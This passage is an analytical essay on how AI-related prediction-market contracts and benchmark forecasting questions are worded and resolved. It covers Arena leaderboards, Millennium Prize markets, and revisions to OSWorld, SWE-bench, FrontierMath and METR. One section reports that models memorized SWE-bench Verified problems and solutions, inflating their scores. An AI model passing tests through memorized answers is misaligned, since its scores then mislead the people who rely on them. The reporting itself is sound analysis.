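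Other counts give higher rates. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found 558 disputes among 140,582 Polymarket events up to October 2025, or 0.4%. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or 1%. The studies cover different periods and count different things, since one question can have several proposals.

None of these figures is an error rate, because they include frivolous objections to correct answers and omit wrong answers that nobody challenged.

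Disputes are much more common in some kinds of market than in others. Mahrous found a dispute rate of 0.08% for markets settled by an automatic price feed and 0.15% for those settled by a sports body. The rate was 1.01% for markets where Mahrous could not identify a source, and 1.64% for markets on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a particular word. The study gives no separate rate for AI markets. The rate is probably near the low end of this range for contracts that depend on a leaderboard score, and near the high end for contracts on whether a company has "announced AGI".

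Markets with more complicated rules were also disputed more often. In a comparison of disputed markets with similar undisputed ones, each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Markets with any clause about unusual cases, such as a postponement or an unavailable source, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. But among markets with such clauses, those that covered more cases had fewer disputes. Mahrous suggests that writers add these clauses when they expect trouble, which seems more likely than the clauses causing disputes.

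Wen and colleagues were more sceptical about the role of wording, concluding that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation. They gave AI models the rules of disputed and undisputed markets in equal numbers, and the best model classified only 57% of them correctly. The two studies are compatible, because wording can raise the risk of disputes across thousands of markets without reliably predicting which ones will be disputed. Even among the 5% of markets that Mahrous's model rated riskiest, more than 98% had no dispute.

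### What "best AI model" means in a contract

Some of the best-known AI markets are Polymarket's monthly contracts on which company has the best AI model. They are resolved using scores from Arena, a website where visitors enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena calculates the scores from these votes. A 10-point lead means the higher-scoring model should win about 51.4% of direct comparisons, excluding ties. A contract can therefore resolve in favor of a company whose lead most users would not notice.

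The fine print deals with several complications:

- The judge reads the leaderboard at a fixed time on the closing date, so a better model released that evening doesn't count.
- The contracts use scores with "style control" off. Style control is a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Without it, a model can gain from writing longer answers with more headings and bullet points.
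- Some contracts use a model's score and others its rank. Models whose scores are too close to separate statistically can share a rank.
- If there is a tie, the higher unrounded score wins. If those are equal too, the company whose name comes first in the alphabet wins.
- If the site is down, the market waits for it to return. If the site has gone for good, Polymarket uses another source.

The order of these rules can decide the winner even when the models and votes are the same. Suppose a company called Zephyr scores 1,502 and one called Birch scores 1,498, and the margin of error puts both in first place. A contract on the highest score resolves to Zephyr. A contract on rank also resolves to Zephyr if unrounded scores break the tie, but to Birch if the tie is broken alphabetically instead. If style control then moved Zephyr to 1,485 and Birch to 1,491, a contract that used the adjusted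 scores would resolve to Birch.

Kalshi has a similar contract on coding. It pays out based on which company leads the coding average on the benchmark LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (商傳媒, 2026). Later corrections to the leaderboard don't count.

In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest coding score, 85.99, while OpenAI had four of the top six models. A market headlined "Who leads in AI coding?" would have resolved to Anthropic if its rules went by the highest-scoring model, or to OpenAI if they went by the number of models near the top.

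Kalshi listed nine companies, and all nine contracts pay nothing if another company wins. A panel of eight experts put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%, and the fifth-placed model came from Abacus.AI, which had no contract. If the panel was right, fair prices for the nine contracts would add up to 90.5 cents, and rescaling them to 100% would overstate every listed company's chances. The question on the 2025 ARC Prize avoided this problem by offering "Another organization" as an answer.

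The panel gave Anthropic a 35% chance and OpenAI 36.7%, while Kalshi's traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic. The gap may come partly from different views of the technology and partly from the resolution rule, since the company already leading wins unless another company gets a better model onto the leaderboard in time.

Contracts on the "best model" can measure something very different from what the phrase suggests. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* reports that a group of AI agents produced the proof with a next-generation OpenAI model. Five weeks later, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported Polymarket's prices for which company would have the best model at the end of October, with Google at 70%, Anthropic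 at 23%, and OpenAI below 1%.

Those prices forecast which company's listed model people will prefer in short conversations, which is useful to know, but they are a poor measure of which laboratory has the most capable AI. Arena's votes come from ordinary users who compare single answers and may have no way to tell which model could solve a hard research problem over several days. A model also has to be on the leaderboard to win, however good it is. The prices therefore don't show that traders thought little of OpenAI's research.

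These contracts also give an advantage to people with inside information. Employees of an AI company may know when its next model will be released, and people who run a leaderboard may see new scores before the public does.

### Gold medals at the olympiad

Public availability led to opposite rulings in Manifold's markets on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and grading requirements could have done the same. Google and OpenAI both had gold-level scores, but only Google's was officially graded. A market that required official grading could therefore still have resolved Yes because of Google's result, unless it was specifically about OpenAI.

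Traders priced Polymarket's 2025 contract as an almost certain No despite the gold-level scores. Polymarket nevertheless kept the same resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, for its 2026 market. According to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, the market resolves Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal", or if either contest's website shows that an AI has won its challenge or prize.

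This time Struct recorded trades at 82 cents for Yes. Traders may have expected an AI to win one of the two contests, or expected the judge to follow the headline. The price is consistent with either explanation.

The market was also tiny, with 99 traders and about $6,000 of trading. Challenging a proposed resolution usually requires a $750 bond, an eighth of that amount. Few people would risk $750 to correct a ruling on a $50 position, so Polymarket's procedure protects small AI markets less than large ones.

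### The Riemann hypothesis and the Millennium Prize

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, verified the proof, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week earlier, forecasters still expected the result in 2035.

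The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. Several markets on AI and these problems already existed, and the proof fits the criteria of some much better than others.

| Market | Main requirement | How the November proof fits |
|---|---|---|
| Next Millennium Prize (apparently Kalshi's) | The Clay Institute announces an award | No award so far |
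| AI solves a Millennium problem before 2035 (Manifold) | No human assistance during the solution | Probably fails, since Alpöge guided the work |
| Human or AI proves Riemann by 2028 (Manifold) | Peer review and a prestigious journal | Could count as a collaboration once published |
| OpenAI proves Riemann first (Manifold) | OpenAI's proof is the first made public | Fails, since Anthropic's came first |

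The Millennium Prize contract has the clearest judge. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* reproduces the rules, which require the Clay Institute to officially announce an award. In mid-2026, the contract's prices implied a 3% chance of an announcement before 2027, 38% before 2030 and 58% before 2035.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute has since explained that a correct proof isn't enough, because mathematicians must also understand it and it must gain broad acceptance. The institute's rules also require a wait of at least two years after publication. Someone who predicted in June that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis within six months, and bought the "before 2027" contract at 3 cents, would almost certainly lose the money despite having been right about the mathematics.

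OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result could make the same contract hard to resolve. Mathematicians can solve that problem either by proving that the equations' solutions always stay smooth or by finding a case in which they don't, and OpenAI found such a case. But the contract requires "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". If the institute gives OpenAI the prize, the main rule points to Yes, but a literal reading of this clause points to No. Yes would be the more sensible ruling, since the original problem allows either kind of solution. The writer probably added the clause with problems like the Riemann hypothesis in mind, where a counterexample would disprove the conjecture.

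The amount of human help matters most in Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?*, which allows people to set up and train the AI but not to assist with the solution. One commenter took this to mean that a human could not provide any part of the solution. Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, which would ordinarily count as assistance. The Navier–Stokes proof may come closer to qualifying because AI agents produced it, but a judge would still need to know what instructions people gave the agents along the way.

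Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* handles credit better by offering separate answers for people, AI and collaboration. In February 2026, traders gave 20% to collaboration, 3% to AI, 1.7% to people alone and 75% to no proof. The proof must also pass peer review and appear in a prestigious journal. The original version was 17 million lines of computer code, which no referee could read in the usual way. If publication takes too long, the market could resolve to "no proof" even if the theorem has been proved.

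Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* is better drafted on this point because it separates the date of a proof's discovery from the date of its general acceptance. The date of public release decides who was first, and the market's creator can extend the deadline while experts check a proof that OpenAI released in time.

### Ambiguous wording and inside information

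People with inside information have to predict the ruling too. An official who knows an attack is coming can still lose money if the judge decides it wasn't a "strike". In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) examined 32 markets from publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading on Polymarket and could not classify 14 of them because terms such as "strike" and "custody" were unclear.

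The overlap could be explained by the fact that military events are hard to define and a few people have secret information about them. It doesn't show that ambiguity attracts insiders, and Nechepurenko, who had no comparison group of ordinary markets, makes no causal claim. The counts also need checking, because the paper says the unclear markets include all six in its Iran group and all twelve in its Venezuela group, which would make at least 18.

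One of the Iran contracts, with a deadline of 30 April 2026, shows how wording can affect a price. In *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, Nechepurenko (2026) found that 11% of the contract's eventual rise to a dollar had happened by just before the event became public. Measured at a time based on the resolution instead, the figure was −33%, meaning the price was below its opening level even though the contract eventually paid out. Nechepurenko connects a price near zero with doubts about how the judge would read the wording. If the price had fallen to roughly zero, the −33% implies that it opened at about 25 cents. Anyone who took the low price as evidence that the event hadn't happened would have been misled.

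There is stronger evidence that some traders know more than others. Nechepurenko summarises work by Gomez-Cram and colleagues, who tested whether each account's profits could be luck. They simulated each account's trades 10,000 times, changing only whether it bought or sold, which they chose at random for each event. About 3.1% of accounts did better than chance could easily explain. Of the accounts classified as skilled on one set of events, 44% were also classified as skilled on another.

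Some people have also bet using secret information. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army sergeant with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. Mitts and Ofir, whose study Nechepurenko also describes, estimated suspicious profits across the site at $143 million. That figure comes from a statistical screen for unusual bets, so it probably includes profits from some people who were skilled or lucky.

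None of these methods can show why a trader was right. A trader who is good at predicting developments in AI can have the same record as one who is good at predicting Polymarket's rulings. Nechepurenko lists uncertainty about resolution criteria among the problems that none of the methods solves.

### Does money improve the wording?

Supporters of real-money markets argue that traders won't risk much on a vague question, so sites have a reason to write clear ones. Mahrous found some support for this. He scored each market's specificity, adding points for a named source, a date and a number, and subtracting them for vague phrases. Of the markets with a score of 0, 50.5% reached $1,000 in trading, compared with 83% of those with a score of 3. The Kalshi coding contract, which sets an exact hour and has a rule against later corrections, is consistent with this argument.

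But people also bet heavily on markets with unclear wording. Among the markets whose disputes Mahrous could observe, disputed ones had 8.6% of the trading volume, so on average they were about 28 times as large as the typical market in the group. This is partly because people are more willing to risk $750 on an objection when more money is at stake. Still, the large sums didn't lead anyone to fix the wording beforehand. Wen and colleagues describe a market with over $200 million in trading on whether Ukraine's president would wear a "suit", which ended in a vote by token holders on whether a dark jacket counted. In June 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace.

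Traders can profit from finding ambiguities, but not necessarily from reporting them. A trader who notices that a Millennium Prize contract depends on the Clay Institute's timetable can sell to people who have read only the headline. If the trader asks for a clearer title, the opportunity disappears. The site has more reason to improve its wording, but it earns its fees before anyone discovers the problem. Polymarket's second olympiad contract suggests that a site may not fix the wording of a small market even after a year of evidence.

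Profit is also an unreliable measure of forecasting skill, even when a question is perfectly worded. Gu and colleagues describe an event with a true probability of 60% and a market price of 50 cents. A forecaster who says 90% is less accurate than the market, but buys Yes and makes an average of 10 cents a share. They also prove that a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can always find a profitable strategy if there is enough trading, though common betting methods may lose money.

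Real money probably improves rules about dates, sources and ties, where traders can point to specific gaps and the site can easily fill them. It does much less to make the contract match the headline question. Traders can make just as much money from a precise contract about Arena votes as from one about the most capable AI, and the contract about votes is far easier to settle.

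## Benchmarks that change while a question is open

When a forecasting question uses a benchmark score, the answer is a published number that depends on which tasks the model attempted, who ran the test, how many tries the model had and what software it used. Any of these can change between the day someone makes a forecast and the day the question resolves.

In AI Digest's survey for 2025, respondents forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks by 31 December 2025. The table gives the results as Epoch AI reports them. Respondents could also add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

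| Benchmark | Tasks | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real faults and requests in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | Hacking competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
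| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The last column averages 81%, so as a group the respondents estimated their uncertainty well. But for most of these benchmarks, a careful judge could have defended a different outcome, a different starting record, or both.

### OSWorld's tasks changed in the middle of the year

OSWorld tests whether an AI system can use a computer, for instance to add page numbers to a document. In July 2025, halfway through the forecasting period, its makers replaced much of it. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent roughly two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. They kept the files in the same place, and most people went on calling the benchmark OSWorld.

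Many of the problems came from live websites. Speedtest.net had removed an export function that one task needed, and other sites had begun to block automated visitors. The programs that score each task also sometimes rejected correct answers. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed these programs, to keep old and new scores comparable. But fairer scoring can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't improved, and the lab advises people to compare new results with other new results.

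Reviewers at Epoch AI found that the July revision had changed most of the task instructions, and that about 10% had changed again since. Another 10% or so of tasks rely on live web data. One task is to find the cheapest New York hotel for the following weekend. Its scoring program looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible. The reviewers also found serious errors in about 10% of tasks.

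The survey's organisers first published an outcome of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. Both figures are above the median forecast of 60%, and a system called CoACT-1 had already reached 60.76% on the revised tasks by July. Forecasters therefore underestimated the result, by about 6 or 13 points depending on which outcome is used.

Comparing the result with human performance is much less reliable. The final outcome seems to put AI just ahead of the 72.4% human score in the survey's background text, but that score came from students who took the original tasks, before the repairs. The students also attempted 369 tasks, while most evaluators leave out eight that need Google Drive. A system that solves 262 of the remaining 361 scores 72.6%, or only 71.0% if the missing eight count as failures.

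### RE-Bench resolved on five tasks out of seven

The RE-Bench question specified "the original 7" tasks, which should have prevented arguments about versions. But the outcome of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five of those tasks.

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code a model starts with and 1 matches a strong human solution, though scores can go above 1. Gemini's average of 1.13 on five tasks gives a total of 5.65 points, so if it had made no progress on the other two, its average over all seven would have been 0.81. The survey's background text included estimates of the highest achievable score on each task. If the missing tasks were the two with the highest estimates, 2.53 and 2.51, and Gemini had reached both, its average would have been 1.53.

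The median forecast of 1.1 would have been exactly right if the two missing scores averaged about 1.03. That is quite possible, but the five-task result doesn't show it. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini if somebody had tested them.

### Different evaluators, different scores

The survey's starting record for FrontierMath was o3's 24%, which came from OpenAI's tests, with an adjustment for cost. The final record of 40.7% came from Epoch AI's tests, which had put o3 at no more than 18.7%. The record rose by about 17 points in 2025 if measured from 24%, but by 22 points, almost a third more, if measured from 18.7%.

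The gap was wider for o3-mini, a smaller model. A comment on the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of 32% with Epoch AI's 11%. A question about whether any model had reached 20% would have resolved differently depending on which evaluator's score was used.

Such gaps can arise without cheating, because evaluators may allow a model more computation, give it different tools or use different problems. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) explains that Epoch AI's standard scores for the original version use 290 private problems from the main set and 48 from a harder group called Tier 4. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and, according to Binksmith and colleagues, had the problems and solutions except for 50 that Epoch AI held back. This makes a high score from OpenAI harder for outsiders to interpret,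 even if the company never trained on the problems.

### Was o3's SWE-bench score the best of five?

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, when the record was between 55% and 62%. Binksmith and colleagues didn't count the new score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts.

Their rule makes sense. A model that solves a task half the time will solve it at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, but someone then has to pick out the successful attempt. On SWE-bench, that requires running hidden tests, which a working programmer wouldn't have. The rule for RE-Bench was the opposite. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, which copies the survey's question, accepts the best of many attempts because the human participants could also see their scores as they worked. One of the record RE-Bench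 scores at the end of 2024 was the best of 128 half-hour attempts.

OpenAI's own descriptions suggest that the 71.7% was not a best-of-five score. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025), models get five tries "to generate a candidate patch" (a proposed code change), and a model that fails after five has failed the task. That wording could also describe best-of-five scoring, but the o3-mini system card uses the same phrase about five tries and explains that OpenAI averaged the results of all attempts that produced a non-empty patch. Under this method, if two of five patches pass the tests, the task adds 0.4 to the total, compared with 1 under best-of-five.

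This method is still slightly generous, since a task counts as fully solved if four attempts produce nothing and the fifth works. The paper on o3 also doesn't explain the averaging, so some doubt remains, but the organisers probably excluded the score because of a misreading.

The size of the gain in 2025 depends on whether it is counted. SWE-bench scores rose by 19 points if the year started at 62%, but by 9 if it started at 71.7%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* used 72% as its starting point and called progress surprisingly slow, because the best score by mid-2025 was only 74.5%.

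Evaluators also differ in which tasks they run. Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its computers. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page also notes that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. A model that solves 382 of 477 tasks scores 80.1%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 76.4% to 81.0%, depending on how it does on the other 23.

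### The same model in different harnesses

Changing the harness can affect a model's benchmark score more than a year of progress does. In OpenAI's tests, o3-mini scored 39% on SWE-bench Verified with a public harness called Agentless and 61% with the company's internal tools, though the two versions of the model differed slightly. On OSWorld, XLANG Lab found that o3's score ranged from 9.1% to 23.0% depending on how many steps it could take.

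The choice of harness can also change which company is ahead. Suppose one company's model scores 95% on a benchmark with a harness adapted to that company's models and 70% with the standard harness, while a rival's only published score is 80%, with the standard harness. A question about which company scored higher would resolve to the first company if any harness counted, and to the rival if only the standard harness did.

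Both of the first company's scores are valid. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, while an adapted one better shows what a model can do with tools its makers have prepared.

### A starting record that was already out of date

The Cybench question gave 35% as the record, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. Binksmith and colleagues learned of that result only after running the survey.

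The median forecast of 62% was 27 points above the stated record. If respondents had expected the same gain from 45%, the median would have been 72%, half as far from the outcome of 82%. Nobody knows how many of them reasoned that way. Based on the written explanations, Epoch AI suspects the forecasts were low partly because some respondents didn't extrapolate existing trends and some thought laboratories would be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking.

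The question also specified Cybench's original 40 tasks, but Anthropic had reproduced only 39. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those, or 82%. With the missing task included, the score would be 80% or 82.5%, depending on whether the model solved it, so this gap in coverage, unlike RE-Bench's, makes no practical difference.

### What has happened to SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

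Less than two months after the survey's deadline, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, the tests for one task require a function named "get_annotation", but the instructions never mention that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

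That percentage amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the problems except these would score 83.6%. To reach the median forecast of 88%, it would also have to pass at least 22 of the faulty ones. Epoch AI had doubted that faults were holding scores near 80%, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5–10% and models had between them solved 87% of the problems. The audit makes faults a more likely explanation.

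Models can pass a faulty problem if they have memorized the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. It also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later release of the software had added the parameter the hidden tests required.

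The finding also raises a question about the survey's outcome, because the 80.9% record belonged to Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in OpenAI's test. In the Manifold copies of the survey's questions, scores "will be accordingly adjusted or disqualified" if there is evidence that contamination, meaning prior exposure to the answers, substantially increased them. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination had added, so a judge applying this rule would have had no obvious number to adjust the score by.

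Not all other organisations have abandoned the benchmark. Vals AI, an independent evaluator, labels its SWE-bench page as archived, but There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which collects published scores, still calls it the current standard. The page lists a score of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The median forecast of December 2025 was about four months early, if this score measures what the forecasters had in mind. By OpenAI's count of faulty problems, a model with that score on all 500 problems must have passed at least 20 of the faulty ones.

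FrontierMath is still in use, but the name now covers several different tests. Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June 2026. According to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) and removed five more, together about 43% of the original 300. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven.

Removing problems can raise a model's score even if the model solves no more of them. At the end of 2025, the best Tier 4 score was 18.8%, or nine of the 48 private problems. If the seven removed problems were all private and that model had solved none of them, its score would become nine out of 41, or 22%. A Manifold market on events in 2026 refers only to the top score on Epoch AI's leaderboard, so if that score is close to the market's threshold, the resolution could depend on which version of the benchmark the leaderboard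 shows.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, and Epoch AI described the tier as saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). This means that AI had solved each problem at least once, but a single model might not be able to solve them all in one run.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a much harder set of 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. Each model works alone in a fixed harness with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four models scored zero. Someone who reads only "FrontierMath" in a question's title could therefore be thinking of a benchmark that AI has nearly solved or one that it has barely begun to solve.

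### Which of the survey's results would change

| Benchmark | Published conclusion | Another defensible reading | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Forecast almost exact | 0.81 to 1.53 on all seven tasks | Could be too high, too low or right |
| SWE-bench Verified | Forecast somewhat too high | Faulty tests held scores down, or contamination raised them | Still too high, but for unclear reasons |
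| Cybench | Forecast much too low | Record was 45%, not 35% | Still too low, perhaps partly because of the survey |
| OSWorld | Forecast fairly close | Outcome of 66.3% | Still too low, by half as much |
| FrontierMath | Forecast almost exact | Corrected problems might give another score | Holds for the original version only |

Epoch AI's overall conclusion that the median forecasts were mostly about right holds up reasonably well. No plausible correction would show that the forecasters as a group badly misjudged benchmark progress in general. The two most impressive-looking results, on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, are also the two whose exactness depends most on the method of measurement.

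Rankings of individual forecasters are less robust. Suppose one person had forecast 0.9 for RE-Bench and another 1.3. With an outcome of 1.13, the second would be closer. If Gemini had scored 0.6 on each of the missing tasks, the average over all seven would have been 0.98, and the first would have been closer.

### METR's time horizon

A score on the benchmarks above is the share of tasks a model solved, but METR's time horizon is a statistical estimate, so METR can revise the figure for an old model without running that model again.

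METR first estimates how long each software task takes a human expert who is new to the project. It then tests a model on the tasks and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In a simplified version of the curve, a model with a horizon of *h* hours completes a task of *t* hours with probability

*h*/(*h* + *t*)

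A model with a 50% horizon of five hours then has an 80% horizon of 1.25 hours, since 5/(5 + 1.25) is 0.8. A question has to specify the percentage, because one horizon can be several times as long as the other.

Long horizons are hard to measure because the test contains few long tasks. Suppose it has ten tasks of about 16 hours and a model completes eight. On the simplified curve, the model's horizon is 64 hours. It would be 37 hours if the model had completed seven tasks, and 144 hours if it had completed nine. One lucky or unlucky run can therefore change the estimate by about a factor of two. The real method also uses results from shorter tasks, but these do little to locate the limit of a model that completes nearly all of them.

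In January 2026, METR's record time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, and Ajeya Cotra forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra noted on Planned Obsolescence that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, and that adding them would somewhat change the mix of tasks. At the upper end of the forecast, the horizon would be too long for METR to measure properly. A month later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

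Early in 2026, METR moved from version 1.0 of its estimates to version 1.1, which used a larger set of tasks and changed the estimates for existing models. Such a revision can affect how a question resolves if it asks whether the record will pass some number of hours. The January record was 4% short of five hours, so a small upward revision could have pushed a model from the previous year past a five-hour threshold.

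A revision can also make progress seem slower. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies a question from AI Digest's 2026 survey. The judge takes the models that set a record when released in the previous 12 months and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against time. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope of that line.

If the horizon rises from 5 hours for one model to 20 hours for another released a year later, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months. If a new version of the benchmark raises the first figure to 6 hours and leaves the second unchanged, the doubling time becomes 6.9 months. Soon after version 1.1 appeared, one trader noticed that it had raised the estimates for late 2025, which would make growth during 2026 look slower than it was.

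The same trader calculated that a three-month doubling time would require a horizon of about 85 hours by late November. New tasks were already needed at 24 hours, so the question is hardest to settle if AI improves very quickly. Forecasters who expect rapid progress must also consider what the judge will do without a reliable measurement. LEAP's panel faced a milder version of this problem when METR updated its results while the panel's survey was still open.

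### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks (37 in January 2026) into one number for each model. This helps with saturation, because a new benchmark can take over from an old one. The top score at the end of 2025 was 154, and the record had been rising by about 15.5 points a year.

The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *k*. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

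1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

and a computer searches for the values that best match all the known scores. Models don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model that scores 73% on it has a capability of about 160. If results from other models later suggest that the benchmark's difficulty is 148, the same 73% implies a capability of about 158, a drop equal to about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. With dozens of benchmarks, each has a smaller effect, but new or corrected scores can still shift past estimates a little. The index includes FrontierMath, so the corrected version of that benchmark could shift them too.

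Epoch AI also has to fix the scale by convention, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores the same. If it changed the convention, 170 would no longer represent the same level of capability as when people made their forecasts.

Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* divides possible scores into ranges, most of them five points wide. At one point, traders gave the range from 170 up to 175 a 29% chance and the next range 19%. If the top model had 174.5 points, an upward revision of half a point would move the payout from the first range to the second.

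### How the 2026 questions deal with change

AI Digest wrote explicit rules for such changes into several questions in its 2026 survey. The table compares those rules, as they appear in the Manifold copies, with the 2025 rule for Cybench.

| Question | Rule if the measure changes | What the judge must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 2025 | Use the original 40 tasks | Whether a score on fewer tasks counts |
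| Epoch Capabilities Index, 2026 | Use the latest official scores, but adjust them or rule Ambiguous if their meaning changes | Whether the meaning has changed, and how to adjust |
| METR doubling time, 2026 | Use a new set of tasks if it is a "clear successor" of comparable difficulty | Whether it is one, and what to do if it isn't |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A, 2026 | Use the latest official version, or rule Ambiguous if OpenAI publishes no results | Very little |

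Using the original tasks keeps the meaning of a forecast fixed, but only if someone keeps running them. This is realistic for Cybench, whose 40 problems don't depend on outside websites, but not for OSWorld, because some of its original tasks can no longer work.

Using the latest official score nearly always produces an answer, but a new version of the benchmark may measure something different from what the question originally asked. OSWorld 2.0, a later version of OSWorld, has 108 long tasks. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, its main score counts a task only if the system passes every checkpoint, and tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Even the leading models score low. If a question about OSWorld automatically switched to the newest version, the best score could fall sharply even in a year when AI had improved.

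The "clear successor" rule would exclude OSWorld 2.0, because its tasks are much harder. It would probably accept METR's version 1.1, which measures the same thing with more tasks. But the METR rule doesn't cover what happens if a new set of tasks isn't a clear successor. The judge would presumably go back to the old tasks, but METR might no longer be testing new models on them.

One trader on the METR market pointed out that the formula would still produce a result if METR stopped publishing altogether. It would use the record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 to calculate a doubling time of 3.7 months, and the question would resolve without ambiguity but with hardly any information about 2026.

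The rule for the Epoch Capabilities Index gives the judge the most freedom. An adjustment can save a useful question if Epoch AI only changes the scale, for instance by adding ten points to every score. If Epoch AI also changes the benchmarks, several adjustments may be reasonable, and traders would have to guess which one the judge will choose. The criteria name Eli Lifland as the final judge, so traders at least know whose reasoning to predict.

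The 2026 questions on METR and the index also limit how much computation a model may use, which must cost no more than people would for the same result. To calculate the limit, the judge ranks the tasks by what a person would charge. Suppose there are ten tasks costing $10, $20 and so on up to $100, and a model solves six. The judge adds up the prices of the six cheapest tasks, which come to $210, then adds $60, the highest of those six prices, for each of the four unsolved tasks. The limit is therefore $450.

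A judge can apply this rule to one benchmark if the evaluator publishes its costs. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the judge would have to check the costs and the number of attempts on 37 benchmarks, then recalculate the index without any results that broke the rule. In practice, the judge will probably accept Epoch AI's number unless someone points out a serious problem.

The judge also decides whether to count late results. If a company releases a model in 2026 and an evaluator tests it in 2027, the judge may include the result. This allows a real advance to count even when testing is slow, but the criteria set no deadline for late results.

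## Tests of AI systems as writers and judges of questions

Writing a precise question takes time, and so does resolving it months later. Researchers have tried using language models for both tasks. In a few experiments they had people check the results, which allows rough estimates of the models' error rates.

### Drafting 14,073 questions to keep 1,499

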